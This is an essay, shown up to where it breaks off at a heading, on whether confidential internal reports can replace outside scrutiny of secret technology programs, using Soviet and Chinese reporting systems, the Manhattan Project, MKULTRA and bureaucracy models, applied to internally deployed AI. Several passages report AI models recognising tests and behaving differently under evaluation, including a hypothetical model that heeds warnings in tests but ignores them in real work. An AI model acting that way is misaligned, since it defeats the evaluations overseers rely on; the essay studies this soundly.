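# Whether Internal Channels Can Substitute for Outside Scrutiny of a Secret AI Program

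## What a leader must learn, and from whom

Governments have often built dangerous technology in secret, including atomic bombs, biological weapons and spy aircraft. Secrecy keeps rivals from copying the work, but it also keeps away the people who usually find the faults in a new technology, such as scientists at other laboratories, reporters, or the neighbours of the plant. A president or chief executive who wants to know whether the technology is safe therefore has to find out from the program's own staff, or from inspectors and security officers who work for the same state.

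Whether a leader can learn enough from internal channels alone is an old question about dictatorships, which govern without a free press, and lately a question about artificial intelligence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that the most advanced AI systems will run first inside the companies that build them. This is called internal deployment, meaning that a developer uses an AI system within its own organisation before releasing it, or without releasing it at all. Some systems may never be released, because a company whose best model can do the work of AI researchers, its scarcest labour, may gain more by keeping the model than by renting it to competitors. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence of how carefully companies check such systems before using them.

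### Who can speak without permission

An alarm is a report by someone with relevant knowledge that a technology may cause serious harm. It can reach a leader through an internal channel, which runs through people who answer to the leader and informs no one outside. It can also come from outside scrutiny, which is examination by people who can learn of a danger, speak about it and be heard without the program's permission. All three abilities are necessary, so a retired engineer who knows about a flaw but can't get any newspaper to publish what he knows does not provide outside scrutiny.

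Whether a source provides outside scrutiny usually depends on whether that person can speak without the program's permission, not on their job title. The Associated Press article *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship* describes a reporter for China's state news agency, Xinhua, who covered the early coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan. She told her readers that the disease did not spread between people, but warned senior officials in a confidential report of a mysterious and dangerous illness. Although she was a journalist, she was acting as an internal channel when she gave that warning.

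Permission comes in degrees, so internal channels and outside scrutiny are two ends of a scale. A cleared independent reviewer is near the middle, as an expert who may see secret material and whose career and budget do not depend on the program under review. Embedded evaluators work for a third party but sit inside an AI developer, with continuing access to its systems and staff. They can fall almost anywhere on the scale, depending on the agreements they have signed.

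| Who | Can they reach the leader without the program's consent? | Can they tell the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer in the program | Seldom; the report goes through a manager | Only by leaking |
| Inspector or security officer from another agency | Yes, through that agency's own superiors | No |
| Cleared independent reviewer | Yes | Only the unclassified part |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
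| Independent scientist, journalist, foreign observer | Yes, by publishing | Yes |

People lower in the table are freer to speak but mostly know less. The engineer sees the system every day, while the foreign observer may have only a satellite photograph. A whistleblower has the knowledge of someone in the top row and speaks as freely as someone in the bottom row, usually by breaking a rule. Stix and colleagues propose a gentler approach in which developers would share a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies before using it internally. More people would then know about the system, but they would all still have to keep it secret.

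### What there is to hide

A secret AI program is one whose managers keep its existence, capabilities, safety findings or incidents from the public and from most of the state. Any of these can be secret while the others are not. A company can advertise a model and publish its scores on mathematics problems but withhold a worrying test result. A government can announce that it is building military AI and classify everything else about it. The victim of a cyberattack may learn much about what an AI system can do without knowing that the system exists. A developer can also disclose incidents without releasing the model involved, as OpenAI did when it published an account of pausing internal deployment of a new model after incidents.

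Outsiders can ask questions about a program, and legislators can demand a briefing on it, only if they know it exists. If they know about the program but its safety findings are hidden, they may see a product that appears to work and have no reason to look further.

### Five steps from danger to decision

A warning prevents harm only if it gets through five steps.

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. That person reports it.
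3. The people in between pass it on undistorted.
4. Someone independent checks it.
5. A leader acts on it in time.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works at a government laboratory that uses an unannounced AI model to write its software. In safety tests, the model stops when it encounters a warning, such as a note telling it not to alter a certain file. But in the logs of its ordinary work, she finds that it repeatedly continues past such warnings. She suspects that it can tell a test from real use and behaves better in tests.

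Her suspicion is reasonable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve AI models 746 records and asked which came from tests and which from real use. It scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record. Random guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest did best.

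It may also be getting harder to notice when a model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, on two successive models from the developer Anthropic. When asked afterwards, the newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older one. But it mentioned being in a test without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older model. An engineer who relied on such remarks would have concluded that the problem was going away. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

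Suppose she does notice. She must then decide whether to tell a manager who has promised a delivery date about a pattern in some logs that she cannot fully explain. If she writes it up, the manager may summarise it as "some variance between test and operational results, under review", and the head of the division may cut that sentence for length. This is filtering, the loss, softening or delay of bad news as it passes through a hierarchy. Nobody has lied, and each edit would be easy to defend.

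The leader must also learn whether the engineer is right. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming work. The models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of the gap in the invented case. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their written reasoning identified the test's goal, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen warn that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, a gap between test and use can come from a dangerous model or a badly built test, and a leader cannot tell which from one engineer's memo.

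Checking therefore takes access as well as independence. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* recounts that, as Anthropic prepared the model, its own evaluators and two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, all found that it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition. Bad behaviour rose in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. No outsider could have run that experiment without the company's help, and the outside evaluators were able to test the model because the company let them in.

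Even a correct and well-checked memo can arrive too late, for instance after the laboratory has used the model to write part of its successor. If each of the five steps works four times in five, independently of the rest, the warning gets through about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). In practice the steps affect one another, since an engineer who expects her manager to suppress a report has less reason to write it. Outsiders have to get through the same steps, and a journalist is most likely to fail at the first, by never hearing about the logs.

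### The Soviet and Chinese bodies

The Soviet Union and China supply much of the evidence on how these steps go, because in both a ruling Communist Party stood above the government and controlled the press. The party's Central Committee was an assembly of up to several hundred senior officials, and its permanent staff supervised industry, science and the army. The Politburo, one to two dozen leaders at the top of the party, made the important decisions. The KGB, the Soviet security police and foreign intelligence service from 1954 to 1991, reported to the party leadership without going through factory directors. Each Soviet industrial ministry ran a whole branch of production, including its factories and often its design institutes, so the officials who had to report a dangerous design might well be the ones who had approved it. Internal reference bulletins (*neibu cankao*) are confidential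 digests that Chinese journalists and officials write only for leaders. Zhou Jun (2021), in *中国共産党の「耳目」*, traces Xinhua's bulletin to 1949 and lists riots, corruption, accidents and epidemics among its subjects.

### Why a feared ruler hears less

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the underlying problem the dictator's dilemma. A ruler can command praise, but the more people fear him, the less he can learn from their praise. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) illustrates this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. The Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him all their prizes, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

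Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turn the idea into a small formal model. Let p be the probability, before anyone speaks, that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always gets praise. An unpopular one gets praise anyway with probability q, and q rises with repression because more people pretend. A ruler who hears praise should then believe that he is popular with probability

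p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Praise is conclusive if nobody pretends (q = 0), but the ruler learns nothing from it if everybody pretends, because q is then 1 and the formula returns p.

Gehlbach and colleagues wrote about popularity, but the formula works as well for a safety report. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that a reactor or an AI model has a flaw, and that his staff would know about it if so. If they would always report a flaw, an all-clear removes the doubt. If they would keep quiet half the time, an all-clear still leaves about a 5% chance of a flaw. If they would never dare to report one, the chance stays at 10%. The leader's difficulty is that the all-clear looks the same in all three cases, and he has no direct way to find out how frightened his staff are.

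On their account, repression does not always leave a ruler worse off. It deprives him of information but also makes it easier to send out the police as a precaution. A very repressive ruler can crack down without knowing whether he needs to. A moderately repressive ruler may gamble that the cheers are sincere, as Nicolae Ceauşescu did when he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in 1989; he was dead within four days. Such a ruler's potential opponents may also misread the public mood and stay at home.

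None of this compensation carries over to a technical danger. Fear can keep a crowd off the streets, but it cannot make a reactor safer, and a design flaw can cause an accident whether or not anyone knows about it. The leader still loses the information. This can happen in a democracy too, where an engineer who risks a promotion or a security clearance has a milder version of the same reason to keep quiet, so q is probably lower there, but hardly zero.

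### Two claims about confidential warning

One view is that a leader with several confidential sources hears enough. A competent ruler doesn't depend on a single ministry. He also hears from the security police, the party and journalists who write only for him, and each of them can gain by exposing what the others have covered up. If three sources each stay silent half the time, independently, all three will be silent only one time in eight. Dimitrov (2023), in *Dictatorship and information*, argues that communist regimes were especially good at building such systems, and treats overlapping channels as a remedy for distorted reports. According to The China Story, China's internal bulletins survived even the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution because top leaders found them valuable. Defenders of confidential channels can add that insiders see the actual data, that an expert may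 write more frankly in a sealed memo than in a newspaper, and that a sealed memo reveals nothing to foreign rivals.

Sceptics reply that incentives, secrecy and punishment prevent the most important warnings. A report of a leaking valve reaches the leader, but nobody wants to sign one saying that his favourite project rests on a mistake. Sources who report independently on the valve may all stay silent about the project because they fear the same man, and the chance that they all stay silent then rises from one in eight back towards one in two. Secrecy makes this worse through compartmentalisation, which restricts each person's knowledge to what their own task requires, so fewer people can notice a problem. A dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists told the Associated Press that frank internal reports had become risky under Xi Jinping, though according to the article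 the effect on decisions is unclear.

It matters a great deal whether people have to volunteer the information. Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* distinguishes the "involuntary collection of information", such as spying, which any regime can set up, from information that people offer voluntarily, which only certain regimes can get. Until the engineer writes down her suspicion about her model, it is information she would have to volunteer. An informer in the canteen cannot report what she has told nobody, although a capable inspector who read the same logs might come to suspect the same thing. Dimitrov and Wintrobe were also writing about political discontent, which thousands of people feel at once, whereas only four or five people may know about a technical flaw.

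The record is also lopsided, because outsiders learn about failed warnings when a disaster follows or an archive opens, while a secret warning that worked leaves little evidence. The China Media Project asked in 2018 whether candid information still reached Xi and concluded that nobody could know. Known failures therefore prove that internal channels can fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how often they do.

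## The case that confidential reports can warn a leader

An internal channel can work without a wise leader or a brave official. The best argument that such channels can replace outside scrutiny assumes only that everyone involved acts in their own interest.

A leader has good personal reasons to avoid a disaster. His rivals will blame him for it, and he may well be harmed himself. Arthur Compton, one of the scientists in charge of the American wartime bomb project, had to consider whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his reaction: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance". Self-interest is a strong guide when a danger would spare nobody, but a weaker one when the harm would fall on a distant province or on the leader's successors, or when he thinks that losing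 a race to a foreign rival would be worse.

A confidential report is also less risky for its author than a public one. A Soviet engineer who published a complaint abroad could expect prison, and an American with a security clearance could expect to lose it and perhaps face trial. Neither risks that by writing to a superior. A confidential report also lets the leader change course without anyone seeing that he was wrong. But it usually has its author's name on it and goes to the people who decide on her promotion, whereas a newspaper can hide its source from her boss.

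Rivalries inside the state also give the security police a reason to expose a ministry's faulty plant. The KGB sent its superiors reports of bad construction at the Chernobyl nuclear plant years before the accident.

Finally, a convinced leader can act at once, without a hearing, vote or press campaign. President Eisenhower apparently approved America's first spy satellite in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope. Such speed is useful for stopping a dangerous project in an emergency, but the leader could also restart the project without debate.

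### What communist leaders knew

The rivalry argument has the most evidence behind it, largely from Dimitrov's work. He compared communist Bulgaria with China since 1949, added shorter studies of eight other regimes, and interviewed 96 people in six countries. He also used archives, including the files of the Bulgarian interior ministry. Where he could, he relied on papers written for regime insiders, because they reveal more about secret work than what governments choose to release.

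State Security supplied the leaders with information from its agents and informants, and the party supplied citizens' complaints and denunciations of officials. The official news agencies wrote reports for them that the public never saw. Bulgaria's agency produced a "Special Addendum", and Xinhua produced *Neibu cankao*, the best known of the internal reference bulletins.

Such a bulletin uses a news agency's regular reporters but frees them from the usual censorship. A correspondent in a province can send Beijing a story that no newspaper in the province would print, without approval from the local officials it embarrasses. Dimitrov counted the reports on hunger and famine in *Neibu cankao* between 1949 and 1964, a period that includes the famine of 1959 to 1961, in which tens of millions died. Leaders had a confidential source on hunger, written by people outside the farming bureaucracy,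 but it did not prevent the famine.

Collecting reports is only the first step, because Dimitrov distinguishes raw data from intelligence and information. A list of jokes told in Sofia is raw data. Somebody has to use it to answer a question, such as whether shoppers are angrier than last year, and an analyst has to turn the answer into something a leader can act on. Early in their rule, communist regimes mostly built institutions that punished open dissent after it occurred. Later they added institutions that tried to detect grievances before people acted on them, so that the state could offer concessions.

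Dimitrov's boldest claim is that elections, protests and a somewhat freer press serve mainly as a display of the government's responsiveness, while the real information travels upwards in private. Other scholars have argued that autocrats learn about their subjects from these public channels. If Dimitrov is right, a ruler could do without most of them and lose little knowledge of the public mood. No other finding in the book supports the case for substitution as strongly.

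Some of the intelligence the leaders received was very good. In 1983 the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, predicted that opposition would grow around the peace movement in the churches and spread to environmental and human rights groups, which it did. In 2005 the Beijing police sent a text message to every mobile phone registered in the city, warning people not to join an anti-Japanese demonstration planned for the next day, and nobody marched. But China's leadership was largely unprepared for the uprising in Lhasa in 1959, and in 1999 both of its security ministries were surprised when some 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement gathered outside the leadership's compound in Beijing after organising by email and online bulletin boards.

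Warnings did not always help a leader. Todor Zhivkov, who had ruled Bulgaria for decades, knew in the summer of 1989 that the country was restless and that members of his own Politburo were plotting against him. They removed him in November. According to Matovski's (2024) review of Martin K. Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information*, the plotters found the courage to act only after reading the security services' reports on popular discontent. In terms of the five-step test, the news was noticed, reported and passed on, but Zhivkov could not act on it, while other readers of the same reports could.

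### From angry crowds to faulty designs

All this concerns discontent, which is unusually easy to sample. If a security service's informants hear the private opinions of one person in twenty, and 10,000 people in a city are angry, the service will hear from about 500 of them, which is plenty. If only five engineers know about a flaw in a reactor, the chance that an informant hears from any of them at the same rate is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), and that informant still has to understand what he has heard. Laboratories may have more informants than city streets do, but those informants are usually there to watch for spies and dissidents.

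This matters because, by Dimitrov's own account, raw data becomes intelligence only when someone asks a question. The police know in advance that people may be angry, so they can ask about it. Nobody asks about a hazard that nobody above the laboratory has thought of, even though the evidence may be in a test log that has already gone to headquarters.

Many matching reports can also be weaker evidence on a technical question than on public opinion. If fifty people in Leipzig complain about the government, that is strong evidence that people there are unhappy. If fifty engineers report that a reactor is safe, and all fifty rely on the same calculation, the leader in effect has one report. He needs someone who can redo the calculation, because he can't settle a technical dispute by finding out what most people think.

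Even for discontent, the systems had blind spots. Dimitrov finds that the state had trouble monitoring ethnic minorities who lived in compact settlements, such as the Tibetans. A weapons laboratory is similarly a closed community, with its own language and a habit of not explaining itself to visitors. The comparison is limited, since the state picks and pays the laboratory's staff. A physical hazard also doesn't try to evade detection as a conspirator does, so an inspector who asks the right question can go back and measure it.

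So the book supports the claim that a closed state can learn what large numbers of people feel. Showing that it can also learn of a danger known to a few specialists would take different evidence, about whether a specialist inside a secret program can pursue an unwelcome idea at all.

### How secrecy can shelter an unwelcome idea

In *Secret Innovation* (*International Organization*, 2024), Joseph and Poznansky give a reason to think confidential reports can warn a leader. They use a game-theoretic model of a researcher and her manager to explain why secretive agencies such as the CIA have come up with so many radical inventions, when most research finds that open organisations innovate better.

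An employee has an idea that might turn out very well or very badly. A pilot study would tell her and her manager more, but it could harm them politically if it came out, because it could look wasteful or immoral. Whoever authorises a step bears the full political harm from it, and the other bears only a fraction, x, for having been around. In an open organisation she needs the manager's permission for the pilot, but in a secret one she can run it without telling him.

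In a simplified version, both of them face the same costs: k for the pilot and c for putting the idea to use. Let λ be the chance that the pilot turns out well enough for the manager to go ahead, and B the benefit they then expect. If the idea isn't good enough to adopt untested, the manager will approve a pilot only if

λ(B − c) > k,

while the researcher will run one in secret if

λ(B − xc) > k.

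The difference comes from x, the researcher's share of the next step's cost. She knows that if the pilot succeeds, the manager will authorise that step and carry most of its cost. If λ is one in five, B is 10, c is 4 and x is a quarter, the manager will accept a pilot that costs up to 1.2, while the researcher will accept one that costs up to 1.8. A pilot that costs 1.5 will therefore happen only if she runs it in secret, even though they want the same things and weigh the costs in the same way.

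Joseph and Poznansky then let the manager inspect her work for free, with perfect accuracy, and find that he may still choose not to. If he looks, he has to either stop the pilot, for a payoff of zero, or take responsibility for it. If he doesn't look, he bears a quarter of its cost and keeps his one-in-five chance of a net gain of 6, so his average payoff is about 0.8. They call this "don't ask, don't tell".

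One of Joseph and Poznansky's two main examples is the CORONA satellite. The Air Force had the idea first, but its secretary, Donald Quarles, forbade even mock-ups without his approval and would not pay for serious development. The satellite's supporters planned to cancel the project in public and restart it covertly under the CIA. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 complicates the example because it changed officials' minds about satellites, and Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after it as a separate case.

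A worried engineer is in a position rather like that of the satellite's designers. Her manager may refuse to order a safety test because the order would later be proof that he had doubts. In a small secret team whose spending nobody audits closely, she could run the test anyway and bring him data instead of a hunch, and to that extent secrecy could help her warn him.

The comparison fails when she reports her result. In the model, the manager is glad to hear that the pilot succeeded because he shares the benefit. A safety test that finds a flaw brings him delay, expense and perhaps scandal. He already had a reason not to ask what she was doing, and now he has a stronger reason not to ask what she found. The model leaves out findings that the leader would rather not hear, which are the ones that matter here.

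It also shows how hard it is to trust a report that only its author can check. Joseph and Poznansky consider a version in which the researcher alone sees the pilot's results and can write whatever she likes. She will be honest in every case only if the harm from using a bad idea matters 1/x times as much to her as to the manager, or four times as much with the numbers above. They conclude that such programs depend on hiring "unscrupulous patriots", people who don't mind ugly research but care deeply whether the result serves the country.

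Supporters of this view cite Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control. CIA director Allen Dulles set up the program in 1953 with $300,000 exempt from the usual financial controls. Gottlieb's staff gave LSD to people without their knowledge, including Americans whom sex workers had lured to a safe house in San Francisco. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb reported that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful, and key parts of the program ended. The internal channel thus eventually produced an honest and disappointing answer about whether the method worked.

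It did far worse on the question of harm. Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, fell to his death from a hotel window in the weeks after CIA staff secretly drugged him. An internal investigation found that the responsible office had failed to take reasonable precautions, and Dulles wrote Gottlieb a critical letter, but one official warned that a formal reprimand would hurt initiative and enthusiasm. The experiments went on, and nobody widened the inquiry to the program as a whole. Joseph and Poznansky admit that Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his managers, so their account of his motives is an inference. But the record of what followed Olson's death shows that the people in charge were told of a fatal danger and chose to learn no more about it.

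### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build the atomic bomb, is a happier example. Some of its physicists asked whether the explosion would be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy released by that fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

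Three of them, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, gave the answer in a secret report of August 1946. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, chiefly because fast electrons give off X-rays when they pass near nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes instead of heating the surroundings. The fire can spread only if the air gains more energy than it loses. Wherever the physics was uncertain, the three men chose the more dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react almost every time they touched. They still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

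"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" reported a worrying trend in the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. It shrank as the temperature rose, down to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a far larger bomb than any then planned, and even then another effect would have drained the energy away. The paper still called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

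This is about as good as a secret check can be. The people who thought of the danger told their colleagues, were able to calculate it, and got the right answer. They were among the best nuclear physicists alive, and the program had brought them together. A leader who wants to copy this arrangement needs the same concentration of talent inside the program, and a subject on which outside experts can add little.

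Less of the five-step test applied here than it seems, though. The report was written more than a year after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion, and it isn't clear that the physicists had used the same argument beforehand. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because their conclusions had then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. People joked about the danger until minutes before the explosion. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was so startled by the length of the flash that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had ignited.

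It is also unclear whether any political leader heard about it. Daniel Ellsberg, who later worked on American nuclear war plans, found no evidence that the scientists had put the question to the civilian authorities. If he is right, they decided among themselves that the risk was acceptable, and the story shows that insiders can check an alarm well but is very weak evidence about whether they can warn a president. The answer was also the one everybody wanted. Had the physicists found a risk of one in a thousand, they would have had to stop a war-winning project because of disputed arithmetic, and nobody knows whether they would have reported the number or whether the generals would have listened.

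In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner who worked on high pressures and had no part in designing the bomb, wrote to Hans Bethe, a leading physicist of the project, before a planned underwater test. He worried that the water might ignite, and even more that the public might later discover how weak the case for safety had been and turn against science. His letter went up to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, with no visible effect. Bethe discussed the question in a public journal the same month. The argument resumed there in 1975, and in 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a much fuller calculation. They found that setting off the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. Their calculation confirmed the earlier secret conclusion and allowed any physicist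 to check the reasons for the first time.

### Kurchatov's unpublished article

The clearest case of scientists warning the leaders of a closed state about their own technology comes from the Soviet Union. In March 1954, seven months after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb program, and several colleagues warned that hydrogen bombs could be made almost unlimited in size, that there was no real defence against them, and that the fallout from a large war fought with them could end life on Earth.

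The text was written as a newspaper article replying to President Eisenhower's proposal of the previous December to share atomic energy for peaceful use. The Soviet leadership received it, but nobody printed it, so it became a secret memorandum. Historians could write about such episodes only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin No. 4 (Fall 1994)*, for example, carried an article by Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok on how Moscow had entered the age of the hydrogen bomb.

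It contradicted strict official doctrine. Soviet leaders had always told their people that another world war would destroy capitalism and that communism would survive. That same month the premier, Georgy Malenkov, broke with this line in a public speech. TIME's *THE COLD WAR* quoted him as saying that a third world war "would mean the destruction of world civilization".

The dates don't give much support to the idea that the scientists persuaded Malenkov. American newspapers were reporting his speech by 14 March, so Kurchatov's group may have been writing in support of something he already believed. He could have learned it from conversations with them, or from the Americans, who discussed their own weapons in public. Other Soviet leaders, including Nikita Khrushchev, attacked the statement, and within weeks Malenkov was again predicting that nuclear war would end only capitalism. Khrushchev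 later moved towards much the same view of nuclear war that he had condemned. The scientists may have had something to do with that, but no document shows that this article did.

Still, a year after Stalin's death, specialists in a police state wrote plainly about the worst possible consequence of their work, and their warning reached the leaders without officials softening it. That is more than sceptics of internal channels would predict. But Kurchatov had great prestige because he had just given the state its most valued weapon, and an unknown engineer with the same opinion would hardly have got it to the Politburo.

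The warning was also easy for its readers to accept in one respect, because it did not blame any Soviet official, fault any Soviet design, or ask the leaders to stop building bombs, which they went on doing. The danger it described was a war that they could blame on Washington. A report that a Soviet reactor was badly built, or that the next test would poison a Soviet town, would have gone to someone who had approved the reactor or the test. Kurchatov's article does not show whether even he could have got that kind of message through.

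## How career incentives and punishment thin out bad news

Kurchatov could write to the Soviet leadership because he was the bomb program's scientific director. An engineer at one of his laboratories would have sent a warning to a section head, and it would then have had to pass through a department head, the institute's director and a ministry. Each would have decided whether it was worth a superior's time, and most would have shortened it.

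### What happens to a report on its way up

Some bad news is lost through simple error. The economist Gordon Tullock, who published *The Politics of Bureaucracy* in 1965, compared the process to the children's game in which players whisper a sentence down a line. Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, an essay on his work, quotes his view that errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also grow with the complexity of the message. If each person who rewrites a report has a 10% chance of dropping a crucial qualification, the qualification has a 59% chance of surviving five rewritings and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Technical warnings are vulnerable because they often depend on such qualifications. "The pump fails if pressure drops slowly while the backup is off" becomes "the pump may fail in unusual conditions", which is true but too vague to act on.

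Officials' interests mostly push them to hide dangers, whereas simple mistakes would exaggerate dangers about as often as hide them. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs sorted officials by what they want. His "climbers" want power, income and prestige, while his "conservers" want to keep what they have and fear change. His "zealots" are devoted to one policy, such as a new kind of aircraft. A report of a serious flaw is unwelcome to all of them, perhaps most of all to zealots, who may be the reason a secret program exists.

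Downs concluded that distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out, so leaders may get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. He also expected leaders to fear thorough investigations by outsiders, because they know that much of what goes on below them makes no sense given the organisation's goals. His paper condensed a book of about 180,000 words into a few pages and left out the supporting arguments, so these are predictions for others to test.

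Promotion can thin out bad news further over time. Tullock argued that officials rise by pleasing their superiors, which, according to a summary in Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, largely means telling them what they want to hear. If he was right, people who are good at this will be more common in the upper levels of an old hierarchy than in the lower ones.

A boss who wants the truth can still end up with staff who tell him what he already thinks. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models a firm that needs its staff to work hard but can judge their work only subjectively. The boss cannot see the right answer, so he judges each report by how close it comes to his own opinion. A worker who can guess that opinion will shade her report towards it, and the boss will take the result as confirmation that he was right. This pressure comes from the firm's own attempt to reward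 effort. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that conformity tends to move decisions towards the top.

Small adjustments add up quickly. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a serious accident at 20%, and everybody above her knows that the leader thinks it is about 1%. If five officials in turn each move the figure a third of the way towards 1%, the leader reads 3.5%. He may even think his staff have been frank with him, since their figure is more than three times his own.

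Some officials may also deceive themselves. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who dread bad prospects and can therefore be tempted to forget or explain away bad news. When one person's denial makes things worse for colleagues, they find the truth more painful and become more likely to deny it too. In a hierarchy, where everyone's prospects depend on the leader's decisions, both realism and delusion spread down from the leader. An inspector looking for lies in such an organisation might find none, because officials may believe their own false reports.

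### When it pays to report

An official who considers only his own interests can settle the matter with a short sum. Let R be what it costs him to report a danger, in the form of an angry superior, a missed bonus or a reputation for panicking. Let C be the extra penalty he would suffer if he concealed the danger and somebody exposed him. Let q be the chance of such exposure while he still holds his post. (The letter stood for something else in the earlier formula about praise.) He will report when

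q × C > R.

If R is 2 and C is 10, he reports only if q is above 0.2. For a leaking valve, q is well above 0.2, because the valve will probably burst or be noticed within a year. If q is 0.5, his average penalty is 5 for silence and 2 for reporting.

Now suppose he learns of a design flaw that would cause a disaster about once in 200 years, and he expects to stay in his post for five years. The chance of a disaster in that time is about 2.5%. Even if a disaster were certain to expose him, he would lose only 0.25 on average by staying silent, an eighth of what he would lose by reporting. The leader would have to raise C above 80 to change his mind. The condition doesn't include the number of people the disaster would kill, which affects him only through C and his conscience. Many officials have a conscience, but a leader can't count on every official in the chain having one.

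Governments can punish concealment more harshly, but only up to the loss of an official's career or life. Harsher punishment can also raise R, because a government that shoots people for hiding faults will probably be hard on those who caused them, and an official who reports a flaw in his own plant is confessing to it. If R and C both double, the threshold stays at 0.2. Delay makes the problem worse. A report made after a year of silence also reveals the silence, so R then includes part of C.

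Raising q is more promising, and there is some evidence that Chinese officials respond to it. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent online requests for help to 2,103 Chinese counties. About a third of the county governments answered an ordinary request, and they were considerably more likely to answer if the writer threatened to organise a collective protest or complain to higher levels of government. The experiment measured replies to citizens, which officials may find much easier than reporting themselves to their superiors. Still, it suggests that an official who ignores a polite request may act if someone else might report him.

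An official who hides bad news is less likely to be caught in a secret program. No neighbours know what the program is doing, and compartmentalisation leaves few colleagues who know enough to give the official away, so the concealment comes to light mainly when it ends in disaster.

### What several levels do to an alarm

Suppose that five officials stand between the engineer and the leader, and that each passes on a true alarm with probability 0.8. The alarm then reaches the leader 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The five-step test gave the same figure earlier, but here 33% is the chance of success at just one of those steps, passing the alarm on. If each of the other four steps also has a 0.8 chance of success, a danger leads to timely action only about 13% of the time.

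A leader can set up more reporting chains. Downs wrote that duplicate channels and routes that bypass the middle of a hierarchy look inefficient but are necessary, because leaders have to find out how much the official channel distorts information. With three independent chains of five officials, at least one would get the alarm through about 70% of the time.

However, the chains often meet again before they reach the leader. He cannot judge a claim about reactor physics himself, so he passes all such claims to one expert committee or to the chief designer. If this shared check confirms only 30% of true alarms, the overall chance that a true alarm gets through falls to about 21% (0.70 × 0.30), which is worse than with a single unchecked chain. Adding more chains would help little, because the check limits the chance to 30% even if every true alarm reaches it. If the reviewer confirmed 90%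 of true alarms, the chance with the same three chains would rise to about 63%.

The earlier reasoning about an all-clear also applies to silence. Suppose the leader puts the chance of danger at 10%, as in the table, and relies on one chain of five officials that would stay silent about a real danger 67% of the time. Hearing nothing then lowers his estimate only to about 7%.

| Route for a true alarm | Chance that it reaches the leader | Chance of danger after silence |
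|---|---|---|
| One official who passes on 80% | 80% | 2% |
| Five such officials in a row | 33% | 7% |
| Three independent chains of five | 70% | 3% |
| Three chains, then one shared check that confirms 30% | 21% | 8% |

These figures assume that someone at the bottom has already noticed the danger and written it down, that nobody raises false alarms, and that each official decides independently. Real officials influence one another, which can raise or lower the chance that an alarm gets through. If the officials in a single chain are all candid or all frightened together, the chance is higher than 33%, because a candid first official means a candid fifth one. If the officials in three separate chains all fear the same man, it is lower than 70%. The table also assumes that the leader knows how often his officials fail to pass on alarms. A leader who believed that each official passes on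 95% of true alarms would take silence to mean that the probability of danger had fallen to about 2.5%.

False alarms are the best argument for filtering. If a hundred engineers each report one groundless worry a year, somebody has to stop most of those reports, or the leader will stop reading. A hierarchy is useful partly because it discards information. Filtering does harm when officials decide what to discard based on whether passing it on would hurt them.

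### Why a dictator might want newspapers

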